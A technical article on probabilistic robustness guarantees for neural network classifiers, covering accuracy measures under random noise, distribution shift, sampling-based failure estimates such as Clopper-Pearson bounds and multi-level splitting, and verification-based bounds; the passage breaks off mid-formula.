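# Probabilistic robustness guarantees for neural network classifiers, including under distribution shift

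## What a probabilistic robustness guarantee says

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or an X-ray, and returns one label from a fixed list. A network can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still change its answer when someone alters the input too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Robustness means not making such mistakes, and a robustness guarantee is a bound on them, established by a proof or a statistical procedure.

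A worst-case guarantee rules out errors from any alteration to the input up to a certain size. A probabilistic guarantee allows some errors and bounds how often they occur when the alterations arise at random, as sensor noise does. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) gave the first formal definition of a probabilistic guarantee in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. Their example was a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving vehicle. Such a network is unlikely to be trained to perfection, so it can almost certainly fail on some input, and knowing this doesn't help a manufacturer decide whether to put the car on the road. They argued that most applications have some acceptable level of risk, and that for those it is enough to show that the probability of failure is below that level.

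### Loss, perturbations and four measures

Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an input and $y$ for its true label. A loss $\phi(f(x), y)$ puts a number on how bad an answer is. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of the classifier is its average loss over the population $D$ that inputs and labels come from:

$$r(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D}\,[\phi(f(X),Y)].$$

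Under the 0-1 loss the risk is just the error rate, and one minus the risk is ordinary, or clean, accuracy.

Defining robustness also requires describing how inputs may change. A perturbation set $\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes $\delta$. For images, it usually contains every change that alters no pixel by more than some amount $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, researchers often take $\epsilon = 8/255$, which is eight steps on a 256-level brightness scale. A perturbation distribution $p(\cdot\mid x)$ is a probability distribution over changed versions $X'$ of the input $x$. The change may be drawn uniformly from $\Delta$, or the distribution may be closer to a physical process. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* that the distribution can depend on the input, since camera noise can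 be heavier in the dark parts of an image and motion blur varies with the object's speed.

Adversarial accuracy uses only the set:

$$\text{adversarial accuracy} = \mathbb{P}_{(X,Y)\sim D}\,[\,f(X+\delta)=Y \text{ for every } \delta\in\Delta\,].$$

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. An input counts as a failure if even one perturbation among billions causes an error. Experimenters usually estimate robust accuracy by attacking the network, which means searching for a perturbation that causes an error. The search can miss one that exists, so the result is an upper estimate.

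Noise accuracy uses the distribution instead:

$$\text{noise accuracy} = \mathbb{P}_{(X,Y)\sim D,\; X'\sim p(\cdot\mid X)}\,[\,f(X')=Y\,].$$

The total statistical robustness metric is the probability that a classifier gives the wrong label to an input drawn at random and then perturbed once at random. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) introduced this metric.

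Quantile accuracy sits between these two. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, fix a tolerance $\rho$, the fraction of random perturbations around one input that may cause an error, and count the inputs that stay within it:

$$\text{ProbAcc}(\rho) = \mathbb{P}_{(X,Y)\sim D}\big[\;\mathbb{P}_{X'\sim p(\cdot\mid X)}[f(X')=Y]\ \ge\ 1-\rho\;\big].$$

At $\rho = 0.01$, an input passes if at least 99% of its perturbations get the right label. At $\rho = 0$, quantile accuracy is almost the same measure as adversarial accuracy, except that misclassified perturbations with a total probability of zero, such as a single isolated point, count only against adversarial accuracy.

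The last of the four measures is the statistically robust risk, again from Wang, Webb and Rainforth. It keeps the double average of noise accuracy and lets the loss be anything:

$$r^{\text{stat}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{X'\sim p(\cdot\mid X)}\,[\phi(f(X'),Y)].$$

With the 0-1 loss, this risk is one minus noise accuracy. If the noise distribution puts all its weight on the unperturbed input, it becomes ordinary risk. Being able to choose the loss is useful when some mistakes are worse than others. For a self-driving car, failing to detect a pedestrian is much worse than braking when the road is clear.

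Papers differ in what they count as success, which matters when comparing their figures. Webb and colleagues originally measured the probability that a perturbation changes the network's prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. By that standard, a network that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust, which is one reason Wang, Webb and Rainforth switched to comparing with the true label. Both definitions are still used. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025), a guide to the field, and *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) define probabilistic robustness as the probability that the prediction stays the same. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the true label, defining "probabilistic vulnerability" as the probability that the network's highest score for any wrong label is at least as high as its score for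 the right one.

Papers also differ in which inputs they count. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models, excludes every input that the network misclassifies before any perturbation. One of its CIFAR-10 networks has a quantile accuracy of 98.01% at $\rho=0.01$. Its clean accuracy is 83.83%, so that is about 82% of all test images. Robey and colleagues count every image and report 82.32% for a network trained by the same method. Zhang and colleagues consider counting every image a mistake, because a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer isn't robust in any useful sense. This objection is reasonable when robustness only requires the prediction to stay the same. When the prediction is compared with the true label, a consistently wrong answer already counts as a failure, and excluding such inputs makes the score overstate the performance a user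 would see.

### Two networks compared

The measures can rank two networks in opposite orders. Suppose network A never fails on 80% of inputs and fails for half of the perturbations on each of the other 20%, while network B fails for 5% of the perturbations on every input.

A has an adversarial accuracy of 80% and a noise accuracy of $0.8\times 1 + 0.2\times 0.5 = 90\%$. B has an adversarial accuracy of 0%, because every input has some perturbation that B misclassifies, and a noise accuracy of 95%. B classifies each input correctly under 95% of its perturbations, so its quantile accuracy is 100% when the required fraction is 90% and 0% when it is 99%.

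| Measure | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial accuracy | 80% | 0% |
| Noise accuracy | 90% | 95% |
| Quantile accuracy, $\rho=0.1$ | 80% | 100% |
| Quantile accuracy, $\rho=0.01$ | 80% | 0% |

Noise accuracy can give a lower bound on quantile accuracy. If the failure probability averages 5% over inputs, at most half of the inputs can have a failure probability above 10%, so quantile accuracy at $\rho=0.1$ must be at least 50%. At $\rho=0.01$ the same reasoning gives no bound, and B shows that quantile accuracy can be zero.

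The example adapts one that Wang, Webb and Rainforth give for medical imaging, where noise comes from imperfect scanners and from differences in equipment between hospitals. They prefer B, the network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, because more patients get a correct diagnosis. That choice is hard to dispute when each patient has a single scan, but it is less clear when the network sees the same thing many times. If a machine's camera takes twenty frames of each scene, with independent noise in each frame, B makes at least one error in about 64% of scenes ($1-0.95^{20}$) and A in about 20%. A is therefore the better network if one false alarm stops the machine. B is better if the machine goes by the majority of the frames, because B's errors almost disappear while A is still wrong about half the time on a fifth of its inputs.

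The choice of loss can also reverse the ranking of A and B. Under the 0-1 loss, the statistically robust risk is 0.10 for A and 0.05 for B. If the loss for an error is instead 100 on the inputs where A never fails and 1 on the rest, A's risk stays at 0.10 and B's rises to 4.01.

Real networks show a milder form of the contrast. Wang, Webb and Rainforth trained one network on randomly perturbed CIFAR-10 images and another on perturbations chosen to do the most harm, then estimated how often each network classified each image correctly under noise. Both were right essentially all the time on more than 80% of images. On nearly all of the rest, the network trained on harmful perturbations was either always right or always wrong. The network trained on random noise was right only some of the time on many of them, and it had higher accuracy under noise overall, 92.4% against 88.1%.

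### Three places where probability enters

A probabilistic robustness guarantee can take the form "With 95% confidence, the network classifies at least 90% of inputs correctly under at least 99% of perturbations." The three percentages refer to different random events.

The 99% is a share of the perturbations of one fixed input, measured under an assumed noise distribution. The guarantee gives no protection against the remaining 1%, and if the noise in use concentrates on those perturbations, the network may fail far more often. Wang, Zhang and colleagues stress that the true distribution is rarely known, and that the uniform and Gaussian distributions common in the literature are only illustrations. Wang, Webb and Rainforth are less concerned, because they think the distribution need not model the noise in use accurately as long as it gives weight to every perturbation of concern. They found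 that training with one kind of noise gave decent results under another. This is encouraging for training, but it doesn't show that a probability computed under one distribution holds under another.

The 90% is a share of inputs. A pointwise guarantee applies to one particular input, such as one patient's X-ray, while a marginal guarantee holds on average over inputs and may fail for any particular one. Noise accuracy is marginal because it averages the pointwise probabilities of a correct label. Quantile accuracy sets a pointwise requirement for each input, but the share of inputs that meet it is a marginal figure. The inputs that don't meet it could all come from patients with one rare condition, and the figure would still be 90%. Adversarial accuracy has the same weakness. Although it is strict about perturbations, A's 80% leaves one input in five without any protection.

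Nobody can test every perturbation of every input, so an evaluator draws some at random and calculates a bound from the results. The 95% is the confidence level $1-\alpha$, the probability over that random draw that the procedure yields a true bound. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that finding one violation proves that violations exist, while finding none yields only a statistical estimate. An unlucky draw can still produce a false bound. A laboratory that computes a thousand bounds at 95% confidence should expect up to fifty of them to be false, and it will not know which ones. Drawing more samples can raise the confidence level, but it does not extend the guarantee to the tenth of inputs or the hundredth of perturbations that it leaves out.

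If the bound is true, accuracy under noise is at least $0.90\times 0.99 = 89.1\%$. The confidence level should not be multiplied in as well, because it describes the evaluator's procedure, not the next input.

### When the population changes

Every measure above depends on the population $D$. Distribution shift is a difference between the population on which developers trained or tested the classifier (the old population) and the population on which it is used (the new one). Below, $p$ denotes probabilities in the old population and $q$ denotes those in the new one. The joint probability of an input and its label factors in two ways, $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, and the common kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

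Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of labels given inputs stays the same: $q(x)\neq p(x)$ but $q(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)$. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on an older population. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

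Label shift is a change in how common each label is, while the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same, so $q(y)\neq p(y)$ but $q(x\mid y)=p(x\mid y)$. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the standard example, in which a pneumonia detector is trained on X-rays of which 0.1% show pneumonia, and in January it starts flagging 5% of patients. The disease looks the same as before but is more common, so a patient with a symptom such as a cough is more likely to have it. If 60% of people with pneumonia cough and 10% of everyone else does, a patient with a cough has a 0.6% chance of pneumonia when 0.1% of patients have it, and a 24% chance when 5% do.

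In concept shift, the probability of a label given an input, $p(y\mid x)$, changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same. Butler and colleagues give the example of revised treatment protocols, which can lead to different outcomes for patients with identical records. They also list the converse of label shift, in which $p(y)$ stays the same and $p(x\mid y)$ changes, as when new imaging equipment makes the same disease look different.

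These categories can overlap. If the input fully determines the label, a shift can be both a covariate shift and a label shift, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Several factors can also change at once, which Butler and colleagues consider the usual situation in healthcare. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion 2 Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* tested a skin-lesion classifier on a second collection of images with different cameras and a different mix of diagnoses. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, fell by 14.62 percentage points, and the study does not attribute the drop to the cameras alone. The mix of diagnoses can differ greatly between datasets. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 cases were malignant in the test set from the model's original hospital,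 compared with 27 of 103 at a second hospital and 447 of 449 in a third dataset.

Random corruption of individual inputs is a different matter from uncertainty about the population, although both make the data in use unlike the data in training. Wang, Webb and Rainforth draw the line themselves: they assume that noise corrupts individual data points, and they assume no uncertainty about the population those points come from. Their own proof makes the point precise. Noise accuracy is ordinary accuracy on a single new population, the one that results from passing every old input through the perturbation distribution:

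$$q(x',y)=\int p(x,y)\,p(x'\mid x)\,dx.$$

The original population and the noise completely determine the perturbed population. Each perturbed input keeps its label, so the label frequencies don't change, and no choice of noise can represent a surge in pneumonia. A guarantee for distribution shift has to hold for a population that isn't specified in advance. In practice, this means it has to hold for every population in a stated collection, called an ambiguity set. This set can't include every possible population. Lipton and colleagues observe that correcting a classifier for new data is impossible without assumptions about how the joint distribution of inputs and labels changes.

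Suppose the inputs on which network A is fragile grow from 20% of the population to 60%, with nothing else changing. A's noise accuracy drops from 90% to 70%, and its adversarial accuracy drops from 80% to 40%. Network B's noise accuracy stays at 95% because its failure rate is the same on every input, so re-weighting the inputs has no effect. Pointwise guarantees therefore still hold under this kind of shift, but marginal ones may not. If the new population contains inputs unlike any in the old one, or if the correct labels change, B's 95% accuracy is no longer guaranteed either.

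### When someone chooses the perturbation

All of the probabilistic measures assume that perturbations occur by chance, whereas an attacker chooses them. Wang, Webb and Rainforth write that their framework is "not a replacement for adversarial risk" and not a way to train adversarially robust networks. Zhao similarly assigns worst-case measures to security and malicious settings, and probabilistic ones to reliability and safety in benign settings.

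Wang, Zhang and colleagues consider a whole class of perturbation distributions rather than just one, and report the lowest probability of a correct label under any distribution in the class. They prove that if the class contains every distribution on the perturbation set, this probability equals adversarial accuracy, because one of those distributions puts all its weight on the most damaging perturbation, which is the one an attacker would choose. With a narrower class, this probability lies between adversarial accuracy and the noise accuracy of any one distribution in the class.

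Wang, Zhang and colleagues list unsophisticated attackers, who try random noise on a network, as one source of random perturbation. A small failure probability does protect against such attackers. If one perturbation in a million fools the network on a given input, a thousand random attempts have about a 0.1% chance of including one that works. On network B, where the rate is one in twenty, the same attacker needs twenty attempts on average. But an attacker who can compute which way to change each pixel may find the one perturbation in a million within a few steps.

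## Estimating how often a fixed network fails, by sampling

The simplest way to estimate how often a trained network fails under noise is to draw many random perturbations of one input, run the network on each and count the errors. This method, plain Monte Carlo estimation, needs no access to the network's internals, so it works on any architecture. It also gives an exact statistical bound on the failure rate, but it takes a lot of computation when failures are rare.

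### Counting errors

In this section, $p$ is the probability that one random perturbation of a given input causes an error. If the evaluator draws $n$ perturbations independently and sees $k$ errors, then $k$ follows a binomial distribution and $k/n$ is a reasonable estimate of $p$. A guarantee needs an upper bound, though. The Clopper-Pearson bound $p_U$ is the failure probability at which the chance of seeing $k$ errors or fewer would be only $\alpha$:

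$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i}=\alpha.$$

If the true $p$ is higher than $p_U$, the probability of observing so few errors was below $\alpha$. The bound is therefore false with probability at most $\alpha$, for any network and any $n$. It doesn't rely on the normal approximation, which is inaccurate when errors are few.

When there are no errors at all, the sum has a single term and the equation becomes $(1-p_U)^n=\alpha$. Since $\ln(1-p)\approx -p$ for small $p$, the number of error-free draws that brings the bound down to $p$ is

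$$n\approx\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{p}.$$

At 95% confidence, $\ln(1/0.05)$ is about 3, so ruling out a failure probability above $10^{-4}$ takes about 30,000 error-free draws. If one draw is an error, it takes about 47,000 draws. The evaluator has to fix the number of draws $n$ in advance, because drawing until the bound looks good enough makes the probability of a false bound exceed $\alpha$.

The table applies the rule to rarer failures. Its last column uses a timing from Webb and colleagues, who needed about an hour for 5 million draws on a network with roughly 2 million parameters.

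| Failure probability to rule out | Draws at 95% confidence | Draws at 99.9% confidence | Time at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 30,000 | 69,000 | 22 seconds |
| $10^{-6}$ | 3 million | 6.9 million | 36 minutes |
| $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 6.9 billion | 25 days |
| $10^{-12}$ | 3 trillion | 6.9 trillion | 68 years |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the number of draws by only 2.3, while reducing $p$ by a factor of ten multiplies it by ten. The number of pixels and the size of the network affect the time per draw, but not the number of draws.

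Small failure probabilities matter because networks make many predictions. A classifier that labels 30 camera frames a second labels 108,000 an hour, and at a failure probability of $10^{-4}$ per frame, it would mislabel about 11 of them.

Measuring a small probability is harder than showing that it lies below some level. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, give a sufficient number of draws for an estimate to fall within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true value, except with probability $\alpha$:

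$$n\ \ge\ \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{1}{\alpha\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $p=10^{-4}$, a 10% error and 95% confidence, the formula gives 20 million draws. This is conservative, but even the normal approximation gives about 4 million, which is far more than 30,000.

The average failure probability over the whole population is much easier to estimate than the failure probability of one very robust input. Wang, Webb and Rainforth found that a single noise draw per input is often enough, because a small group of fragile inputs accounts for most of the errors. The binomial argument also applies here, so if an evaluator perturbs each of 10,000 independently drawn test images once and counts 500 errors, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the error rate under noise is about 5.4% at 95% confidence.

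Testing extra perturbations of the same images reduces the estimate's error less than one might expect. Network A from the first section fails half the time on a fifth of inputs and never on the rest. With one draw per image, the standard deviation of the result for a single image is 0.3. With infinitely many draws per image, it would still be 0.2, because the evaluator needs more images to learn how common the fragile ones are.

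### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

For single inputs with very rare failures, Webb and colleagues adapted a method called adaptive multi-level splitting, which originated in particle physics calculations from 1951. Splitting uses how close the network came to being wrong, while plain sampling records only whether it was wrong.

The method needs a property function $s(x)$ that is zero or more exactly when the network fails. For a classifier that gives the original input the label $c$, the usual choice is the highest score among the other classes minus the score for $c$. A perturbed image with $s=-0.1$ is nearly misclassified, and one with $s=-10$ is nowhere near. The method then places a ladder of levels $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_K=0$ between typical scores and failure, with $L_0=-\infty$, and writes the failure probability as a product:

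$$P(s(X)\ge 0)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P\big(s(X)\ge L_k\ \big|\ s(X)\ge L_{k-1}\big).$$

If the levels are close together, every factor is large enough to estimate from a modest sample. With uniform noise and the settings from Webb and colleagues' first experiment, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Draw 10,000 perturbed inputs from the noise distribution and compute $s$ for each.
2. Set the next level at the score that the top tenth of the points reach. The estimate of this factor is 0.1.
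3. Discard the points below the level. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 points again, many of them duplicates.
4. Move each point with a Markov chain, which is a sequence of random steps in which each step depends only on the current position. The chain proposes a small random change and accepts it only if the new point is still inside the perturbation set and its score is still at or above the level. After 1,000 proposals per point, the duplicates have spread out and resemble fresh draws from the noise distribution, restricted to that level and above.
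5. Return to step 2. Once at least a tenth of the points have $s\ge 0$, set the last level at zero, use the share of points that reach it as the final factor, and multiply all the factors together.

If the algorithm keeps the top tenth six times and 34% of the points are then failures, the estimated failure probability is $0.1^6\times 0.34=3.4\times 10^{-7}$. The run also produces examples of misclassified inputs.

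If the network had no failures, the levels would keep approaching zero forever. Webb and colleagues therefore added a stopping threshold $P_{\min}$. The running product can only fall, so once it drops below $P_{\min}$, the algorithm stops and returns zero.

The number of network runs grows with the number of levels, and so with the logarithm of $1/p$. Each round takes 10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million runs. Estimating a failure probability of $10^{-12}$ takes about twelve rounds, or 120 million runs, compared with the 3 trillion error-free draws in the table. For common failures, splitting takes more runs than plain sampling, since a single round uses more than 300 times the 30,000 draws that can rule out a failure probability of $10^{-4}$.

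### Tests of splitting

Webb and colleagues first tested the method on a network small enough for formal verification to give the right answers. The network has six inputs and predicts whether two cars on given trajectories will collide. It comes with 500 properties to check, of which 172 can be violated and 328 cannot. Splitting found violations of all 172 and estimated a violation probability of zero for all 328. Plain sampling with $10^{10}$ draws also gave zero for the 328, but missed the eight violable properties whose violations are rarest. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and about 3 minutes with plain sampling.

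The eight misses don't contradict the Clopper-Pearson bound. Ten billion draws without an error support the statement that $p$ is below $3\times 10^{-10}$ at 95% confidence, and that may well be true of all eight properties. But those draws don't rule out errors, and splitting showed that errors were possible here because it could reach much rarer events.

Splitting and plain sampling agreed closely on the violable properties that plain sampling could measure, and 30 repetitions of splitting gave almost identical answers. Keeping the top quarter or half of the points at each level, instead of the top tenth, biased the estimates for rarer events, and longer Markov chains then mattered more.

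Splitting was also tested on image classifiers. For small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, it took a few minutes per image, compared with twenty minutes for 5 billion plain draws. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values as MNIST digits and needed longer chains for similar accuracy. On the 2-million-parameter network, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes. Its estimates matched those from plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare, but there was nothing to compare them with for the rarest failures on these larger networks.

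### Why a very low estimate is not proof of zero

When splitting returns zero, there may still be inputs on which the network fails, with a total probability below $P_{\min}$ or even exactly zero. Webb and colleagues point this out and recommend looking for the nearest counterexample instead when there is an effective adversary.

In one of their experiments the threshold was $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$. On 50 MNIST images, they compared the share whose estimated failure probability fell below this threshold with the share that a worst-case verifier could certify. If the estimates are accurate, the true share of perfectly robust images lies between the two, because the verifier can fail to certify a robust image and splitting can overlook extremely rare failures. The verifier ran out of memory at the two larger of the three perturbation sizes, so only the upper figure was available for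 those.

The search can also miss failures that are much more common than $P_{\min}$. Splitting follows rising scores, which works well if scores climb steadily towards the failures. Suppose instead that only one perturbation in 100,000 lies on the slope leading up to the failures, and the rest lie on slopes leading to harmless peaks. A run that starts with 10,000 points has about a 90% chance of placing none of them on the slope to the failures. All later points are generated from these starting points, so unless a Markov chain happens to cross to that slope, the run misses the failures and its estimate is far too low. Repeating the run a few times may not reveal the error, because every run could miss them.

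The splitting estimate lacks the exact finite-sample bound that plain sampling has, because the Clopper-Pearson argument requires independent draws from the noise distribution. In splitting, many points share an ancestor, so they are not independent. They also only approximate draws from the restricted distribution, and how closely depends on how well the chains have mixed. Webb and colleagues cite earlier theory proving that the estimate is unbiased if the sampling at every level is perfect and the scores have a continuous distribution.

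A safety argument needs an upper bound on the failure probability $p$, and even an unbiased estimate doesn't supply one. If an estimate $\hat p$ is never negative and has mean $p$, Markov's inequality gives $P(\hat p\ge p/\alpha)\le\alpha$, so with confidence $1-\alpha$, $p$ is more than $\alpha\hat p$. This is only a lower bound. An unbiased estimator can still be too low on nearly every run if it occasionally returns a very large value. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) describes a tendency to underestimate as a well-known feature of rare-event simulation.

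In an earlier paper, *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, the same three researchers (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turn splitting into a hypothesis test that declares a network locally robust if the estimated failure probability is below a critical level. Their guarantees hold for a finite number of samples, not only in the limit. But a chain that runs for a limited number of steps only approximates an independent draw, so an evaluator has to check separately how good the approximation is.

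### Using gradients and shifted distributions

Splitting takes random steps without using information about which direction leads to misclassification. The gradient of the score with respect to the input gives such a direction, and developers can easily compute it with the same automatic differentiation they use for training. The 2023 method of Tit and colleagues uses this gradient to propose better moves.

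Gradient-based Markov chains need a smooth distribution, but splitting's levels are sharp cut-offs. Tit and colleagues replace these cut-offs with a gradual weighting. They define $V(x)=\max(-s(x),0)$, which is zero for failures and grows with the distance from failure, and weight each perturbed input by $e^{-\beta V(x)}$. At $\beta=0$ this is the original noise distribution. As $\beta$ increases, inputs far from failure lose weight, and in the limit only failures remain. The algorithm raises $\beta$ in steps, estimates the ratio between successive average weights, and multiplies the ratios. They prove that the resulting estimator is unbiased and converges to the true probability as the sample grows.

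They first checked it on a linear model with a known failure probability, running each method 200 times and counting each gradient computation as two runs of the network. Using the gradient helped slightly at a failure probability of $10^{-6}$, but not with a large computing budget. At $10^{-12}$, the gradient method was clearly better at every budget. A linear model is a favourable case because its gradient is the same everywhere and points straight at the failures. The method also requires access to the network's internals, which an outside evaluator may not have. Zhang and colleagues describe such estimators as more efficient than the black-box method of Webb and colleagues.

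In importance sampling, the evaluator draws perturbations from a distribution that produces failures more often, then corrects for this by weighting each failure by the ratio of its original density to its new one. With Gaussian noise, a natural choice is to centre the new distribution on the most likely failure. If there are several separate groups of failures, the evaluator has to find the most likely point in each. Otherwise a stray sample may land in a group where the new distribution has very low density and receive a very large weight, which ruins the estimate. Bai and colleagues find these points one after another with mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method, and prove that the required sample size doesn't grow exponentially as failures become rarer.

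Finding all the points may be infeasible for images. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) applied the method to an MNIST classifier with just two layers of 20 neurons and called the number of such points "huge".

Researchers are still proposing new rare-event estimators, which remain hard to check. *SCARCE* (2026) compares its estimator on MNIST with subset simulation, an engineering version of splitting that also keeps a tenth of the points at each level. The reference values come from a million plain draws per image. At a failure probability of $10^{-4}$, these values have a relative standard error of 10%, but at $10^{-6}$ a million draws produce only about one misclassification on average. Agreement with the reference is therefore good evidence of accuracy for moderately rare failures, but little evidence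 for the very rare ones for which plain sampling is too slow.

### Formulas in place of samples

For some purposes a quick approximation is more useful than a careful estimate. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, derive formulas for the probability that Gaussian noise leaves a prediction unchanged. With two classes and a linear model, the answer is exact and short. If $g(x)$ is the lead of the predicted class over the other, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel, then

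$$P(\text{same prediction})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{g(x)}{\sigma\,\lVert\nabla g(x)\rVert_2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The fraction is the distance to the decision boundary in units of noise. At a distance of 3.72 units, the failure probability is $10^{-4}$.

More classes mean more boundaries, and some perturbations cross several of them. Adding up the chances of crossing each boundary would count those perturbations more than once. Han and colleagues avoid this by using a multivariate normal distribution that accounts for the angles between the boundaries. Software usually computes the resulting probability by sampling, but for a ten-class problem it samples in nine dimensions rather than the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 image.

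Neural networks aren't linear, so the formula requires a linear approximation. The Taylor estimator uses the network's gradient at the input. A second estimator, which Han and colleagues call MMSE, averages over several noisy copies of the input, which fits the network better across the whole neighbourhood. Both were most accurate for small noise, and the MMSE estimator stayed accurate over a wider range of noise on networks with robustness training, which makes them more nearly linear around each input.

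The Taylor and MMSE estimators are much faster than plain sampling. For 50 CIFAR-10 images on one graphics processor, plain sampling with 10,000 draws per image took 19 minutes and 56 seconds, while the Taylor estimator took 2 seconds and the MMSE estimator, with five noisy copies, took 6 seconds. The text of the paper gives speed-ups of 35 and 17 times, but these runtimes imply about 600 and 200. The accuracy tests of the MMSE estimator used 500 copies, however, so its best accuracy was not achieved at the 6-second runtime.

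Neither estimator gives a bound on a real network. Both were checked against plain sampling with 10,000 draws, which can't rule out a failure probability below about $3\times 10^{-4}$ at 95% confidence, so agreement with it doesn't validate the formulas for rarer failures. The estimators are better suited to ranking inputs and comparing groups. For example, Han and colleagues found that one CIFAR-10 network was much more robust on frogs than on aeroplanes, a difference that a single average over all images would not show.

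### Probability bounds from worst-case verification

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proves a bound on the failure probability without sampling. The network's margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival. *PROVEN* starts from verification programs that compute a linear function, $a\cdot x+d$, that stays below this margin for every input whose pixels all lie within $\epsilon$ of the original, so the margin is positive wherever the linear function is positive.

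Let $\mu$ be the value of the linear function at the unperturbed input. A worst-case verifier assumes that every pixel changes by $\epsilon$ in the most harmful direction, and so it requires $\mu>\epsilon\lVert a\rVert_1$, where $\lVert a\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. If the noise in each pixel is independent, symmetric and at most $\epsilon$, most of the changes cancel out. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent bounded variables, then gives, for positive $\mu$,

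$$P(\text{margin}>0)\ \ge\ 1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\epsilon^2\lVert a\rVert_2^2}\right).$$

A probability of 99.99% requires $\mu\ge 4.3\,\epsilon\lVert a\rVert_2$. When all 784 pixels of an MNIST image have equal weight, $\lVert a\rVert_1$ is 28 times $\lVert a\rVert_2$, so the permitted noise would be about 6.5 times as large as in the worst case if the linear function stayed fixed.

The actual gains were much smaller. Weng and colleagues compared the largest $\epsilon$ they could certify at 99.99% with the largest they could certify in the worst case, averaging each over ten images. On an MNIST network with two layers of 20 neurons, the average was 0.02746 in the worst case and 0.04912 at 99.99%, a gain of 78.9%. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, the gain was 1.6% with the simpler of two methods for computing linear functions, and 10.6% and 15.8% with the better one.

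The rest of their results suggest a reason. Lowering the required probability from 99.99% to 5% increased the certified $\epsilon$ from 0.04912 to only 0.05307 on the small network, and from 0.00264 to 0.00265 on the five-layer CIFAR-10 network. The linear lower bound on the margin, rather than the noise, evidently limits the result. A linear function that has to hold over a larger region lies further below the true margin, and once the region is large enough, the function is useless even for average noise.

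The 99.99% is a share of perturbations and corresponds to a tolerance $\rho$ of $10^{-4}$. Weng and colleagues call it a confidence, but their method draws no random sample, so there is no confidence level. The inequality covers one rival class at a time, so for ten classes one has to add up nine failure probabilities.

The version for Gaussian noise is approximate, because Gaussian noise is unbounded and the linear function holds only within $\epsilon$. Weng and colleagues set the standard deviation to at most $\epsilon/3$, which keeps the noise on any one pixel within $\epsilon$ at least 99.7% of the time. But if the standard deviation is exactly $\epsilon/3$ and the noise is independent across 784 pixels, the noise on all of them stays within $\epsilon$ only about 12% of the time.

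*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) addresses loose linear functions by splitting the input region wherever the bounds are inconclusive and computing new, tighter bounds for each part. This can bring the bounds much closer to the true probability, but the number of parts can grow very quickly with the number of inputs.

### Sampling inputs as well as perturbations

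Most of the methods so far assess one input at a time. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) extends splitting to a whole population of inputs. Its algorithm draws inputs from a generator program, perturbs each one at random, and records the mean and spread of the network's margin. It runs splitting on some of the inputs, fits a linear model that predicts the failure probability from the margins, and applies this model to the other inputs, which saves a great deal of computation. Errors in the linear model carry over to the result, so the output is an estimate, despite the word "certifying" in the title.

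In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) prove a statistical guarantee for the population of inputs. They draw inputs at random and run a local robustness check on each, which returns the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted label. They record this distance and the network's confidence in its prediction. A counterexample is an input with a distance below $r$ and a confidence of at least $\kappa$.

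They want a statement that holds for all values of $r$ and $\kappa$ at once, so that a user can look up the distance that goes with any confidence. Their sample therefore has to include at least one counterexample for every pair $(r,\kappa)$ whose counterexamples have a total probability of $\eta$ or more. Learning theory calls such a sample an $\eta$-net, and a random sample of size $n$ is one with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if

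$$n\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\eta\ln 2}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\ln(2n)-\ln\big(1-e^{-n\eta/8}\big)\Big).$$

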